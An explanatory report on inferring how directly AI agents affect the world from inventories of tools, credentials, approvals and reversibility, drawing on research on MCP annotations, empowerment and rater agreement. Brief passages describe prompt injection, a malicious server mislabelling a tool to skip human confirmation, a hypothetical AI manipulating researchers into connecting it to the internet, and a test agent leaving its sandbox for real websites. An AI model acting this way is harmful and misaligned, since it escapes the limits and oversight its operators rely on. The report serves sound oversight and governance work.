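# Tool and permission inventories as a measure of how directly an AI agent affects the world

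## What is directness of impact, and why infer it from permissions?

Directness of impact is the degree to which an AI system's actions change the world without a human in between. A program that writes and sends a letter has more of it than a chatbot that drafts a letter for someone else to send. Directness matters for safety because a system that acts directly can do damage before anyone has looked at its output. An assessor can measure it with a behavioural test, by running the system on tasks and recording what it does. Alternatively, the assessor can infer it without running the system, using a tool and permission inventory, which is a list of what the system has access to (tools, logins, rights to spend money or delete files).

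This report covers language-model agents. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats the cycle. A tool is a function the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside the model.

Suppose the owner of a small firm connects an agent to her mailbox, her Google Drive and the firm's payment account, then asks it to pay the plumber's latest invoice. The model first outputs structured text requesting a mailbox search for the plumber's name. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the result to the model as text. The model then requests the attached invoice, compares the amount with a quote in Drive, and requests a transfer to the account on the invoice. Each request works only because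 the software holds a credential, which is a key, token or login that proves the agent may use the service. If the owner revokes the payment token, the model can still output the same transfer request, but the software can't make the transfer.

An agent can reach the same files through different combinations of tools and credentials. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can access a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser plus the user's Google login, or a code-execution tool plus access tokens. Removing the Drive tool does little to limit access if the agent can still use the browser and login.

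Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 public tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a widely adopted open standard by which servers offer tools to AI agents. He sorted them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change an external environment. In the plumber's case, the mailbox search is perception and the transfer is action. Action tools' share of usage, measured by downloads of the software packages that contain the tools, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads don't measure how many emails agents sent or payments they made.

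### One definition, two quantities

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, defined directness of impact as one of four characteristics of agency. They decline to draw a line between agents and non-agents. A system is more agentic the more of these characteristics it has, particularly in combination:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal when nobody has spelled out the steps. The owner named the bill to pay and left out where to find it.
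- **Directness of impact:** the degree to which the system's actions "affect the world without mediation or intervention by a human". Chan and colleagues gloss this as having no human in the loop.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far the system behaves as if somebody had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

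They illustrate this with a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the papers, follows the bibliographies and writes the notes. A more agentic system is given only the topic and does the searching and compiling itself. The person is no longer involved in most of the steps, although the only resulting change in the world is one document.

One difficulty with the definition is that it covers both which effects a system can cause and whether a human stands between the system and those effects. These can vary independently. Chan and colleagues write that autonomy, in the ordinary sense of running without an operator, "corresponds most closely" to directness of impact, but they note that many factory robots are highly autonomous yet work inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. Conversely, an agent with a payment token can cause a wide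 range of effects even if its owner must approve every transfer.

Later work mostly separates autonomy from impact. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats autonomy and efficacy (a system's causal impact on its environment) as separate dimensions. Two successive editions of a public catalogue of deployed agents also show the change. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) used Chan and colleagues' four characteristics to select 67 systems, but loosened directness to "little to no human mediation". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the directness criterion with autonomy (the ability to make consequential decisions without continuous user input) and environmental interaction (in practice, write access to a computer and the ability to choose tools). An assessor can determine write access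 from a list of tools, but needs other evidence to assess autonomy.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot that rated impact and oversight separately for ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for assembling agents. Two of the ten, AutoGen Studio and GPT-Academic, got the top rating for both the actions they can take and the environment they run in, because both can execute arbitrary code with few barriers around it. An assessor who looked only at tools would have called them equally direct. But the raters put them at opposite ends of the scale for human involvement, judging that AutoGen Studio never consults the user during a run and that GPT-Academic always does.

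### Why a tool list leaves out the human

Whether a human stands between an agent and its effects depends mostly on settings. Stein writes that an agent's configuration, not its tools, determines its autonomy. Among the agents that Staufer and colleagues describe, ChatGPT Agent needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout, while Perplexity's Comet, which also operates websites for its user, continues without approval once started. Autonomy can also vary within a single product. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business-workflow agents, requires approval of actions by default, but a customer can set up an agent that starts when a database changes and runs in the background without approval.

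Users also change their approval settings as they get used to a product, and the agent's tool list can stay the same when they do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on usage data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions turn on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%.

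Experienced users still seem to monitor the agent, since they interrupt it more often than beginners do, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. In Chan and colleagues' phrase "mediation or intervention", automatic approval removes the mediation, because actions no longer pass through a person, but leaves intervention possible. How much intervention helps depends on the action. A programmer can stop a long series of file edits halfway and restore the old version, but a bank transfer has usually gone through before anyone can interrupt it.

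Anthropic estimates that, of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, 73% had a human in the loop in some way and 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Both figures come from Claude's classification of the calls. In manual checks, Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. The bound is rough because customers may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

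An inventory that also includes the approvals attached to each permission can measure directness better than a bare tool list. It records when approval is required, but not how the user usually handles approval requests.

### From access to effects

Several steps separate an AI system's access from its effects on the world. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, traces these steps backwards from the effects. Effects come from behaviours, meaning what the system does and in what context. Behaviours depend on what the system could do in principle, what it tends to do, and its affordances, the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that it has in its present setting. The framework then goes further back, to the algorithms inside the model, the learning process, the computing power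 and data used in training, and human decisions about security, deployment, training and governance.

Tools and credentials are affordances. Sharkey and colleagues also include the number of people a system interacts with, and they treat guardrails, such as a rule that the system must ask before it spends money, as narrowing its affordances. They distinguish three kinds of capability to explain how affordances shape what a system can do.

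*Absolute capabilities* are all the behaviours a system could exhibit under any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot model in cold storage still has the absolute capability to chat, although nobody can talk to it until somebody loads and runs it.

*Contextual capabilities* are the behaviours a model could exhibit with its current affordances. A model that has the skills to browse the web but no internet connection has browsing as an absolute capability but not a contextual one.

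*Reachable capabilities* also include what the system could do after using its present affordances to get more of them. For example, a model such as GPT-4 may fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but with web browsing it can find an online calculator and get the sum right.

Contextual capabilities are a subset of reachable ones, which are a subset of absolute ones. Granting a tool leaves the absolute set unchanged and enlarges the other two. In the plumber's case, the model could transfer money only in principle until it had the payment token.

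A list of permissions comes closest to describing the contextual set. The reachable set is harder to determine because it includes effects the agent can cause through other programs (its authority, as distinct from its permissions) and because it grows with the model's ability. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a very capable system that can reach the outside world only through a terminal where it exchanges messages with researchers. Its inventory would contain one harmless-looking line, but it might manipulate the researchers into connecting it to the internet. This hypothetical case suggests that two models with the same list of permissions can have different reachable sets.

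An agent's impact also depends on its propensities, meaning what it tends to do among the things it can do. GPT-3.5 usually refused requests for harmful content, though it could produce such content when users wrote prompts designed to get around the refusals. Inventories don't record these tendencies. An inventory would list an agent's permission to delete every file in a company even if the agent never deleted one.

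The inference starts from access because an agent cannot act directly on a bad tendency without it. Stein argues that the underlying model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, and that the agent's tools determine whether that tendency leads to harmful action. A misaligned agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its user, but it cannot itself send an email or empty a bank account.

### Access as a proxy

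A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of one that is impossible or impractical to observe, assuming that the two move together. Research on agents depends heavily on proxies. Stein uses downloads as a proxy for usage. Anthropic uses the time Claude Code works before stopping as a proxy for autonomy, but notes that a more capable model finishes the same job sooner, so working time falls even though humans are no more involved. In a tool and permission inventory, access is the proxy for directness of impact, and it can mislead in similar ways.

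The practical case for inferring directness of impact from permissions is strong. Cihon and colleagues scored their ten applications by reading source code, without running them. They looked for settings that turn code execution on or off, confine the agent to a sealed-off environment, or determine when it must consult a human. They argue that reading code cannot trigger a harmful action during the assessment, costs less than building and running test environments, can be done early in development, and works for large numbers of agents. The safety advantage matters more as models improve. Sharkey and colleagues warn that eliciting dangerous behaviour to study it becomes risky itself once systems can, for instance, copy themselves or deceive their evaluators.

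A further, logical reason is that the two methods err in opposite directions, and it seems to me the better one to state in neutral terms.

A behavioural test can show that a system is able to do something, but Sharkey and colleagues stress that it cannot conclusively show that the system is unable to. With an inventory, an assessor can rule out a direct bank transfer without running the agent if it has no payment tool, browser, code execution or bank credential. If the agent does have them, the assessor knows only that a transfer is possible. A test therefore gives a lower bound on what an agent can do, and an inventory gives an upper bound, provided the inventory is complete and the agent has no indirect route to further access.

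Cihon and colleagues offer code inspection as a complement to running the system, because inspection alone misses behaviour that emerges only in a complex environment, adjustments the agent makes in response to a user, dependence on outside data or networks, and feedback from the agent's own effects on its surroundings. A tool inventory also doesn't show a change of model. Stein contrasts customer-service agents on older models such as GPT-4, which typically handle simple requests, with research agents on Claude Opus 4.6 that keep a long project on course, but the two kinds of agent would have matching inventories if they had the same tools.

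Anthropic argues more broadly that the model, the user and the product together shape an agent's autonomy in a deployment, and that no assessment before deployment can fully capture it. This is an objection to using inventories to measure human involvement, but it applies equally to behavioural tests in a laboratory, where the eventual users are also absent. It is a much weaker objection to using an inventory only to identify the limits of the effects an agent can cause.

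Even the narrower use depends on three questions. The first is whether anyone besides the developer can verify the list, because a list that omits a credential does not give an upper bound. The second is whether wider access means greater risk. Agents with wider permissions might cause more harm, or their operators might watch them more closely. The answer matters for policy because Sharkey and colleagues want an audit whenever a developer proposes to change a system's affordances. The third is whether the list misses some effects, as it may when an agent with no action tools persuades its user to make a transfer for it.

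## What does a tool and permission inventory record?

Each entry in a tool and permission inventory covers one tool and can have ten fields: the tool, the resource it reaches, the operation it performs there, the credential it uses, the spending limit, the approval rule, reversibility, exposure to untrusted content, the owner and the date.

Take a hypothetical online shop that uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads orders and customer emails, sends emails, and writes notes on orders, which staff and other software can also see. It issues refunds of up to €200 each, at most 500 a day, and nobody has to approve them. Its inventory might look like this:

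| Tool | Read orders | Read email | Send email | Write order notes | Issue refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Resource** | Order database | Customer-service mailbox | Any email address | Notes shared with staff and other software | Shop's account with its payment provider |
| **Operation** | Read | Read | Constrained write | Constrained write | Constrained write |
| **Credential** | Agent's own login | Token for the shared mailbox | Same mailbox token | Agent's own login | Payment key issued to the agent |
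| **Limit** | None | None | None | None | €200 per refund, 500 refunds a day |
| **Approval** | None | None | None | None | None |
| **Reversibility** | Nothing to undo | Nothing to undo | Irreversible once delivered | Restorable if old versions exist and nobody has acted on the note | Hard to recover once paid |
| **Untrusted content** | Yes, text that customers type at checkout | Yes, anyone can write to the mailbox | Reads none | Reads none | Reads none |
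| **Owner** | Head of customer service | Head of customer service | Head of customer service | Head of customer service | Head of finance |
| **Date** | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2026 |

### Tool, resource and operation

The tool field shows what kind of effect is possible. In August 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published two ways of sorting tools, following a workshop with about 140 experts. The functional taxonomy in NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* has the three groups that Stein later used to count public tools:

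- **Perception** covers ways to observe the environment, such as internal databases, internet search and physical sensors.
- **Reasoning** covers planning aids, calculators, simulations and memory.
- **Action** covers logins and wallets, operating a computer, running code, software extensions such as a calendar, physical extensions such as a robotic arm, phone calls to humans, and interaction with other agents.

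Some of these action tools are less direct than others. A phone call affects the world mostly through what the person on the line does next, and a login mainly gives access to other tools. The group also doesn't distinguish the refund agent's note on an order from its €200 refund.

The resource field records what the agent can use each tool on. An agent that can email only customers with an open order can reach fewer people than one that can email any address, even if both use the same tool. In guidance on agent identities, Microsoft recommends restricting permissions by resource, data (for instance, only documents with a certain sensitivity label) and operation.

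The operation field records whether the agent can change the resource. The second NIST taxonomy has three levels of permission, which it combines with whether the environment is trusted:

| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusted** | Retrieval from a set of documents | Use of one application | Coding agent in a trusted repository |
| **Untrusted** | Deep research on the open web | Browser use | Use of a whole computer |

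The refund agent belongs under "constrained write" in an untrusted environment, because it can make only certain changes and anyone can email it. An agent that operates a web browser belongs in the same cell. The cell doesn't show how much money either agent can spend or whether a human approves the spending. NIST invites others to add finer levels of write permission and trust.

The workshop participants proposed seven ways to classify tools: by function, access patterns, risk, reliability, modality (text or robot commands, for example), monitoring and autonomy. NIST did not choose one. It notes that risk depends on the conditions of deployment, and that access and autonomy can depend on how a developer implements the tool. Some participants suggested combining several classifications, which is roughly what an inventory does. It has fields for function and access, and it covers parts of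 risk and autonomy by recording reversibility and approvals.

### Credential and identity

The credential field records what credential gives the tool access and whose identity that credential carries. Two tools may share a credential, as the refund agent's email tools do, so an assessor has to list what the credential permits as well as what each tool does with it.

The identity an agent uses also affects how closely a human follows its actions. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes the range of arrangements he sees in his role. At one extreme, a service account belongs to the agent alone and does one job. At the other, an employee at the keyboard lets the agent use their login and answers for the result. Accountability becomes unclear between these extremes, when an agent uses a person's identity in systems that the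 person isn't watching.

A service account also makes the inventory shorter. Clinton's team built an agent that helps with security incidents and gave it three tools: read-only access to production logs, access to Slack, and the ability to draft a Google document. The agent could write only new documents and Slack messages. It could not edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside systems. If it had used an engineer's login instead of a service account, an assessor would have had to consider everything the engineer could do.

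Microsoft warns that teams often don't decide whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's or some mix of the two. After an incident, their logs may then record which tool ran but not who authorised the action. The refund agent has this problem with email because it shares the customer-service address with human staff, and customers can't tell who sent a message from it.

### Limits and approvals

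A spending limit determines how large an effect the agent can have before a human must get involved. The shop needs both its €200 limit per refund and its limit on the number of refunds, because with only one of them the agent could still pay out any sum, either in many small refunds or in a single large one. Together, the limits cap refunds at €100,000 a day, but they don't prevent the agent from sending several refunds to the same customer. Other tools can have limits too, such as a maximum number of emails per hour, but this shop has set none.

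The entry should also show what enforces the limit. If the payment provider rejects refunds above €200, the agent can't exceed the limit with that payment key. If the limit exists only in the agent's instructions, it depends on the model following them. Microsoft advises against relying on instructions in place of hard limits on access, partly because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in content that the agent reads.

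Of the ten fields, the approval rule is closest to the definition of directness, because it shows whether a human must approve the agent's request before it takes effect. A useful entry lists the actions that need approval, the person who gives it and the software that asks for it. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), that software can be the application that runs the agent or the server that carries out the action. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the standard's specification, recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, but doesn't require it.

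*When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) estimates that around 90% of destructive MCP tools have no confirmation step on the server, based partly on a manual check of 40 code repositories. For those tools, approval depends entirely on the application.

Developers can also limit a permission so that a human has to complete the action. Clinton recommends that a personal email agent that uses web search results should by default only draft external emails, leaving a human to review and send them.

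### When is an action reversible?

Requiring approval lets a human prevent an effect, but once the effect has happened, people can repair it only if it is reversible. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect with acceptable effort and expense within the time that matters.

Classical research on automated planning classed an action as either reversible or not, depending on whether some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. According to *POLAR* (2026), later research treats reversibility as a matter of degree. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions with an exact inverse from compensable ones, after which a further action can produce an acceptable state but not the original one. It calls an action irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives ticking a checkbox on an unsubmitted form as an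 example of a reversible action and completing a financial settlement as an example of an irreversible one.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- Somebody has recorded the earlier state in full.
- The agent, or whoever it acts for, can put that state back without needing another person.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

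A sent email can't meet these conditions, because deleting the shop's copy doesn't remove the recipient's copy or change what the recipient knows. The same text saved as a draft is easy to remove. Other people may act on a message before the sender corrects it. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of a supplier who acts on an offer that the sender later withdraws. Withdrawing the offer doesn't undo what the supplier did.

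A shop may be able to cancel a refund while the payment is still pending. Once the money has arrived, the shop generally needs the customer to send it back. The cost of recovering the money also depends on the number of mistakes. A shop might spend an hour recovering one mistaken refund of €200, but 500 mistaken refunds of €5 would be irreversible in practice if recovering them cost more than the €2,500 at stake.

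Attempts at repair can cause new errors. Trofimov and Novikov describe a payment that goes through without the agent receiving confirmation. If the agent tries again, it pays the same invoice twice. If it requests a refund as a precaution, that refund would be wrong if the original payment had failed. The shop's agent could likewise send a customer two refunds, each within the €200 limit, unless the payment system detects that the second request repeats the first.

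If the agent deletes a database that has no backup, the shop permanently loses any data it can't reconstruct from other sources. With a backup, the outcome depends on what the backup contains and who can restore it. Last night's copy lacks today's orders, and the shop may lose sales while it waits for a technician. A backup gives little protection if the agent's credential can also delete the backup. Restoring the database also can't undo a leak, such as the agent emailing the customer list to a stranger.

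Restoring an earlier state can destroy legitimate work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on four versions of a text file that an agent had edited and a person had then changed in a different paragraph. Restoring the whole saved copy erased the person's work every time. Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a human to resolve. Similarly, removing a database table that the agent had created also erased a row that someone had since added. These were small tests on artificial data, so they show how recovery can fail but not how often.

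A label such as "reversible" is therefore not detailed enough for an inventory. The shop could instead write "IT can restore last night's backup; later orders are lost". From this entry, the assessor can see what can be recovered, who can recover it and what would be lost.

### Untrusted content, owner and date

Exposure to untrusted content shows who, apart from the operator, can influence the agent. Clinton counts content as untrusted if an attacker could plausibly write or alter it, which includes outside email, the open web and public code repositories. He puts the agent-specific risk near zero if an agent takes in no such content. That estimate is reasonable for outside attacks, but an agent can also cause harm by mistake, such as by refunding the wrong customer.

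This field shows who might be able to influence how the agent uses its access. It doesn't measure directness, since a refund is equally direct whether an honest customer or a fraudster prompted it. The refund agent reads untrusted text from the order database as well as the mailbox, because customers can type anything into a delivery note.

The owner is the person who answers for the agent's access and can withdraw it. Microsoft recommends recording a named owner and the agent's purpose, which lets a reviewer check whether the agent has more access than its job requires. The owner also needs to see what the agent is doing to be able to intervene. Clinton's reviews check whether the company can tell the agent's actions from the user's, and NIST's monitoring category covers much the same thing. An inventory could reasonably have an eleventh field for monitoring.

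The date is necessary because access changes. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants it broader access than intended. Temporary rights without an expiry date tend to become permanent, so an entry should show when each right ends and when somebody last checked it.

Lists of MCP tools can change much faster than this. A server may also list only the tools that the credential in the request permits, so an administrator and an agent could get different lists from the same server on the same day. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 revision of the standard requires servers to indicate how long an application may reuse a list before fetching it again. The specification's example is five minutes.

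### Why MCP annotations are only hints

It would save assessors a lot of work if tools came with reliable descriptions of their effects. MCP lets a server attach four yes-or-no annotations to each tool, which Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* defines as follows:

- **Read-only:** the tool does not modify its environment. The default is no.
- **Destructive:** the tool can make destructive changes, as opposed to only adding things. The default is yes.
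- **Idempotent:** repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect. The default is no.
- **Open-world:** the tool deals with an unpredictable range of outside entities, as web search does. The default is yes.

Applications can use these annotations to decide when to involve a human, for example by running read-only tools without asking and showing a warning before destructive ones. The defaults are cautious, so an application should assume that an unlabelled tool can modify and destroy things.

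The server's developer supplies the annotations, and the protocol cannot check them. A malicious server could label a tool read-only and use it to delete files. An application that trusted the label would skip the confirmation step, where a person might have stopped the deletion. The specification therefore requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

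The protocol's developers recognised this problem when they designed the annotations. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol project recalls that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how an application could use information it can't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that applications should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The developers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each application decide how much weight to give it. The project recommends network controls or a sealed-off environment to anyone who needs a guarantee.

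Even honest annotations omit most of what an inventory records. A developer could fairly mark both of the refund agent's riskiest tools as non-destructive, because sending an email adds a message and issuing a refund adds a payment. The annotations have no field for the €200 limit, the identity behind the payment key or the missing approval. They also describe each tool separately, but the project notes that the risk of an email search tool depends on the agent's other tools.

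Waghmare and Sufi measured how well the annotations can replace a judgement about reversibility. They converted the annotations of 481 tools into five reversibility classes and compared these with their own draft labels. The classes and labels differed for 118 tools, partly because no combination of annotations corresponded to "compensable" in their conversion. They had drafted the labels with AI assistance and without independent agreement, so the differences don't show whether the converted annotations or the labels were wrong.

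Many tools have no annotations. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official MCP registry and found at least one annotation on 74.0% of them. But a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four annotations on every one. Without that publisher's tools, 52.8% had at least one annotation. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no annotations on 1,626 of 2,766 tools (58.8%). On each server in its sample, either all of the tools had annotations or none did.

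An assessor who filled these gaps with the protocol's defaults would list a harmless weather lookup as potentially destructive. That caution makes sense when an application uses the defaults to determine whether to ask for confirmation, but it would make an inventory much less useful for telling dangerous tools from safe ones. The assessor has to judge each tool's effects from what it does.

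## How are tools and permissions rated, and do assessors agree?

An assessor has to turn inventory entries into ratings to compare agents or decide which ones need closer attention. A directness rating should go up when an agent can cause more effects, or worse ones, with no human in between. Counting those effects exactly is impractical for a real agent, but information theory defines what such a count would measure.

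### Empowerment

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a general measure of how much control an animal, person or robot has over its surroundings. It began with the simplest candidate, the number of actions the agent can perform. Players of the board game Othello use a version of this called mobility, the number of moves open to a player. This count is flawed because different actions can have the same result, as when a reader turns a page with the left hand instead of the right. The same action can also have different results on different occasions.

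Klyubin and colleagues instead treated the agent's actions as a signal that it sends into the world, and the later state of the world, as the agent senses it, as the signal that comes back. Mutual information is the amount that the received signal reveals, on average, about the sent one. Its unit is the bit, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Because mutual information depends on how often the agent chooses each action, they took the highest value that any way of choosing could produce:

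Empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all probability distributions p(a)

Here A is the action (or a sequence of actions), S is the later state, and I(A; S) is the mutual information between them.

The formula becomes much simpler in a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one outcome. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the research that followed, start from the identity I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Anyone who knows the action also knows the outcome, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely, and its value is then the logarithm of their number:

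Empowerment = log₂(number of distinct reachable outcomes)

The length of an inventory is a poor guide to what an agent can do, because four tools may lead to only two outcomes between them (1 bit), while a single tool may lead to 1,024 (10 bits).

Taking the maximum matters when many tools do the same thing. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) considers an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent picked among them with equal probability, the mutual information would be less than 0.1 bits, because the agent would almost never pick the action that differs. Empowerment is the maximum over all ways of picking, so it is 1 bit, which matches the agent's two distinct choices. An assessor would want the same answer for an agent with 99 tools that read a file and one that deletes it.

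Empowerment also resembles an inventory because it measures potential. Salge and colleagues stress that it concerns how an agent could affect the world, whether or not it ever does. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies the measure to humans working alongside a robot. It likewise describes the maximum as a way to score a state, not as a model of what the person will do.

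Empowerment has a serious defect as a rating of risk because it ignores stakes. On a single order, the online shop's refund agent can refund any whole number of euros up to €200, or nothing, which makes 201 outcomes and 7.7 bits. A tool that can only delete the shop's customer database, or leave it alone, has two outcomes and 1 bit. Klyubin and colleagues intended this neutrality. In one of their examples, being able to produce a flash of light and see it makes an organism more empowered, whether or not the flash is useful.

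The result also depends on which outcomes the assessor counts as distinct. If the agent can choose refunds to the cent, it has 20,001 outcomes and 14.3 bits, although the shop can lose no more money than before. An email of 1,000 characters, written with 26 letters and a space, would have about 4,755 bits if every possible text counted as a separate outcome. Any tool that accepts free text would then outweigh everything else in the inventory. To avoid this, the assessor has to judge which differences are important and group outcomes that have no such differences between them.

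The empowerment measure from Klyubin and colleagues also fits directness badly because it counts only effects that the agent itself can perceive. An agent that sends emails but never sees a reply, or any other trace of them, would have no empowerment over the recipients, even though it affects them directly. An assessor can fix this by defining S as the state of the world instead of the agent's sensor readings.

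The other mismatch concerns human approval. A tool that lets an agent choose whether to make a particular transfer gives it 1 bit of empowerment. If a human refuses half of the agent's requests at random, empowerment falls to 0.32 bits, but if the human approves every request, it stays at 1 bit. Under the definition of directness, a human who approves everything still counts as mediation. Empowerment arguably gives the more useful answer here, but to calculate it, an assessor would need to know how the human usually responds.

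### Estimates for language-model agents

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimate a version of empowerment from records of agents at work. They convert the text of each observation and action into numerical summaries, then train neural networks to estimate how much an action reveals about a later state picked at random from the same run. They average these estimates over the situations the agent encountered and call the result effective empowerment.

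Effective empowerment is calculated from the actions an agent chose, without maximizing over possible choices, so it depends on the model as well as on the agent's access. In one test, an agent moved around a small grid with boxes it could push. Its effective empowerment was 0.19 bits when the prompt told the model to reason before each move and 0.01 bits without that instruction, although the same moves were available.

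The experiment most relevant to inventories tested credentials. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the shop-administration site in WebArena, a set of simulated websites for testing agents, so the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 runs. The estimated mutual information averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the minus sign is an error of the approximation. When usernames and passwords were analyzed separately, the difference was statistically significant for passwords but not for usernames, probably because a username alone doesn't give access. The experiment supports giving credentials their own field in an inventory, since logging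 in gave the agent more access through the same browser.

Song and colleagues wanted effective empowerment to serve as a general measure of capability, and it rose closely with task performance on three of the four types of website they tested. On a simulated copy of Reddit, an agent using Qwen2.5-32B left for real websites in 40% of its runs. It scored quite highly while failing its tasks, and Song and colleagues regard that score as artificially inflated. Someone rating directness should not dismiss the high score, because an agent that leaves its test environment for the open internet can affect more of the world.

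The second failure is a problem for any use of the measure. In the retail part of τ-bench, a customer-service test, small models made up many kinds of invalid tool calls, which produced many different error messages. The estimator counted this variety as influence, so an agent that only caused errors could get a high score.

Estimating effective empowerment requires running the agent many times, so it is a behavioural test. An assessor who has only an inventory or the agent's code must judge each entry by hand, and researchers have used scales with a few broad levels to do this.

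### Scoring ten applications from their code

Cihon and colleagues defined three levels of autonomy for each of five attributes. Two of the attributes, actions and environment, fall under impact, and the other three fall under oversight.

| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actions** | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Code execution, which permits arbitrary actions |
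| **Environment** | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that keeps the agent from changing the machine it runs on | Access to both the internet and the machine |
| **Orchestration** | Fixed sequence of interactions between agents | Flexible sequence that must end | No set end |
| **Human in the loop** | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
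| **Observability** | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

At the middle level for environment, the agent runs in a container but can still reach the internet by default, so this level offers less protection than it may appear to.

Most of these levels correspond to a value of an AutoGen setting, such as "always", "terminate" or "never" for human input. The rule for actions put an application at the highest level unless its code explicitly turned off code execution. Like the defaults for MCP annotations, this rule is cautious but puts many different things in the most dangerous category.

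Three researchers scored the applications separately and then agreed on final scores. Eight of the ten applications were rated at the highest level for actions, two at the middle level and none at the lowest. Cihon and colleagues suggest that few people build an agent just to have it chat. Because eight applications received the same rating, the scale could not show differences among them.

Cihon and colleagues also measured how well their individual scores agreed, using a statistic called Fleiss' kappa. It was 0.64 over all five attributes, which they describe as substantial agreement. By attribute, it was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for human in the loop, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. Actions is the attribute closest to a list of tools, so its low agreement is a problem for the whole approach.

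They explain that AutoGen's settings don't determine everything an application can do. A developer can write custom tools or add a second framework, and a rater then has to find that code and work out what it permits. Environment was similarly hard to rate, because an application in a restricted container may still have wider access through calls to other systems. For observability, the raters found it hard to distinguish logs that help a developer from information that shows a user what the agent is doing.

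Cihon and colleagues raise a problem with the scale for human involvement. One agent might ask for approval only after trying several ways of retrieving information, while another asks after every mouse click. They doubt anyone can say which is more autonomous without knowing what kinds of action need approval. A payment agent that asks only before sending money could well have less direct impact than one that asks about every click except the one that sends it.

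### What does kappa measure?

Kappa is a measure of agreement that makes an allowance for luck. Two people who labelled every tool in a list "dangerous" without reading it would agree perfectly, so the raw percentage of agreement can be misleading. The formula is:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of raters who gave an item the same label, averaged over all items. Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement by squaring each label's share of all the ratings and adding the squares. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts.

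The allowance for luck is large when most items belong in one category. If raters put 80% of applications at the highest level for actions and 20% at the middle level, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A kappa of 0.30 then corresponds to an observed agreement of 0.68 + 0.30 × 0.32, or about 78%. The same calculation for each attribute gives:

| Attribute | Applications at lower / middle / higher | Kappa | Chance agreement | Implied observed agreement |
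|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human in the loop** | 2 / 1 / 7 | 0.65 | 54% | 84% |
| **Environment** | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0.60 | 54% | 82% |
| **Orchestration** | 2 / 5 / 3 | 0.67 | 38% | 80% |
| **Actions** | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0.30 | 68% | 78% |
| **Observability** | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.47 | 50% | 74% |

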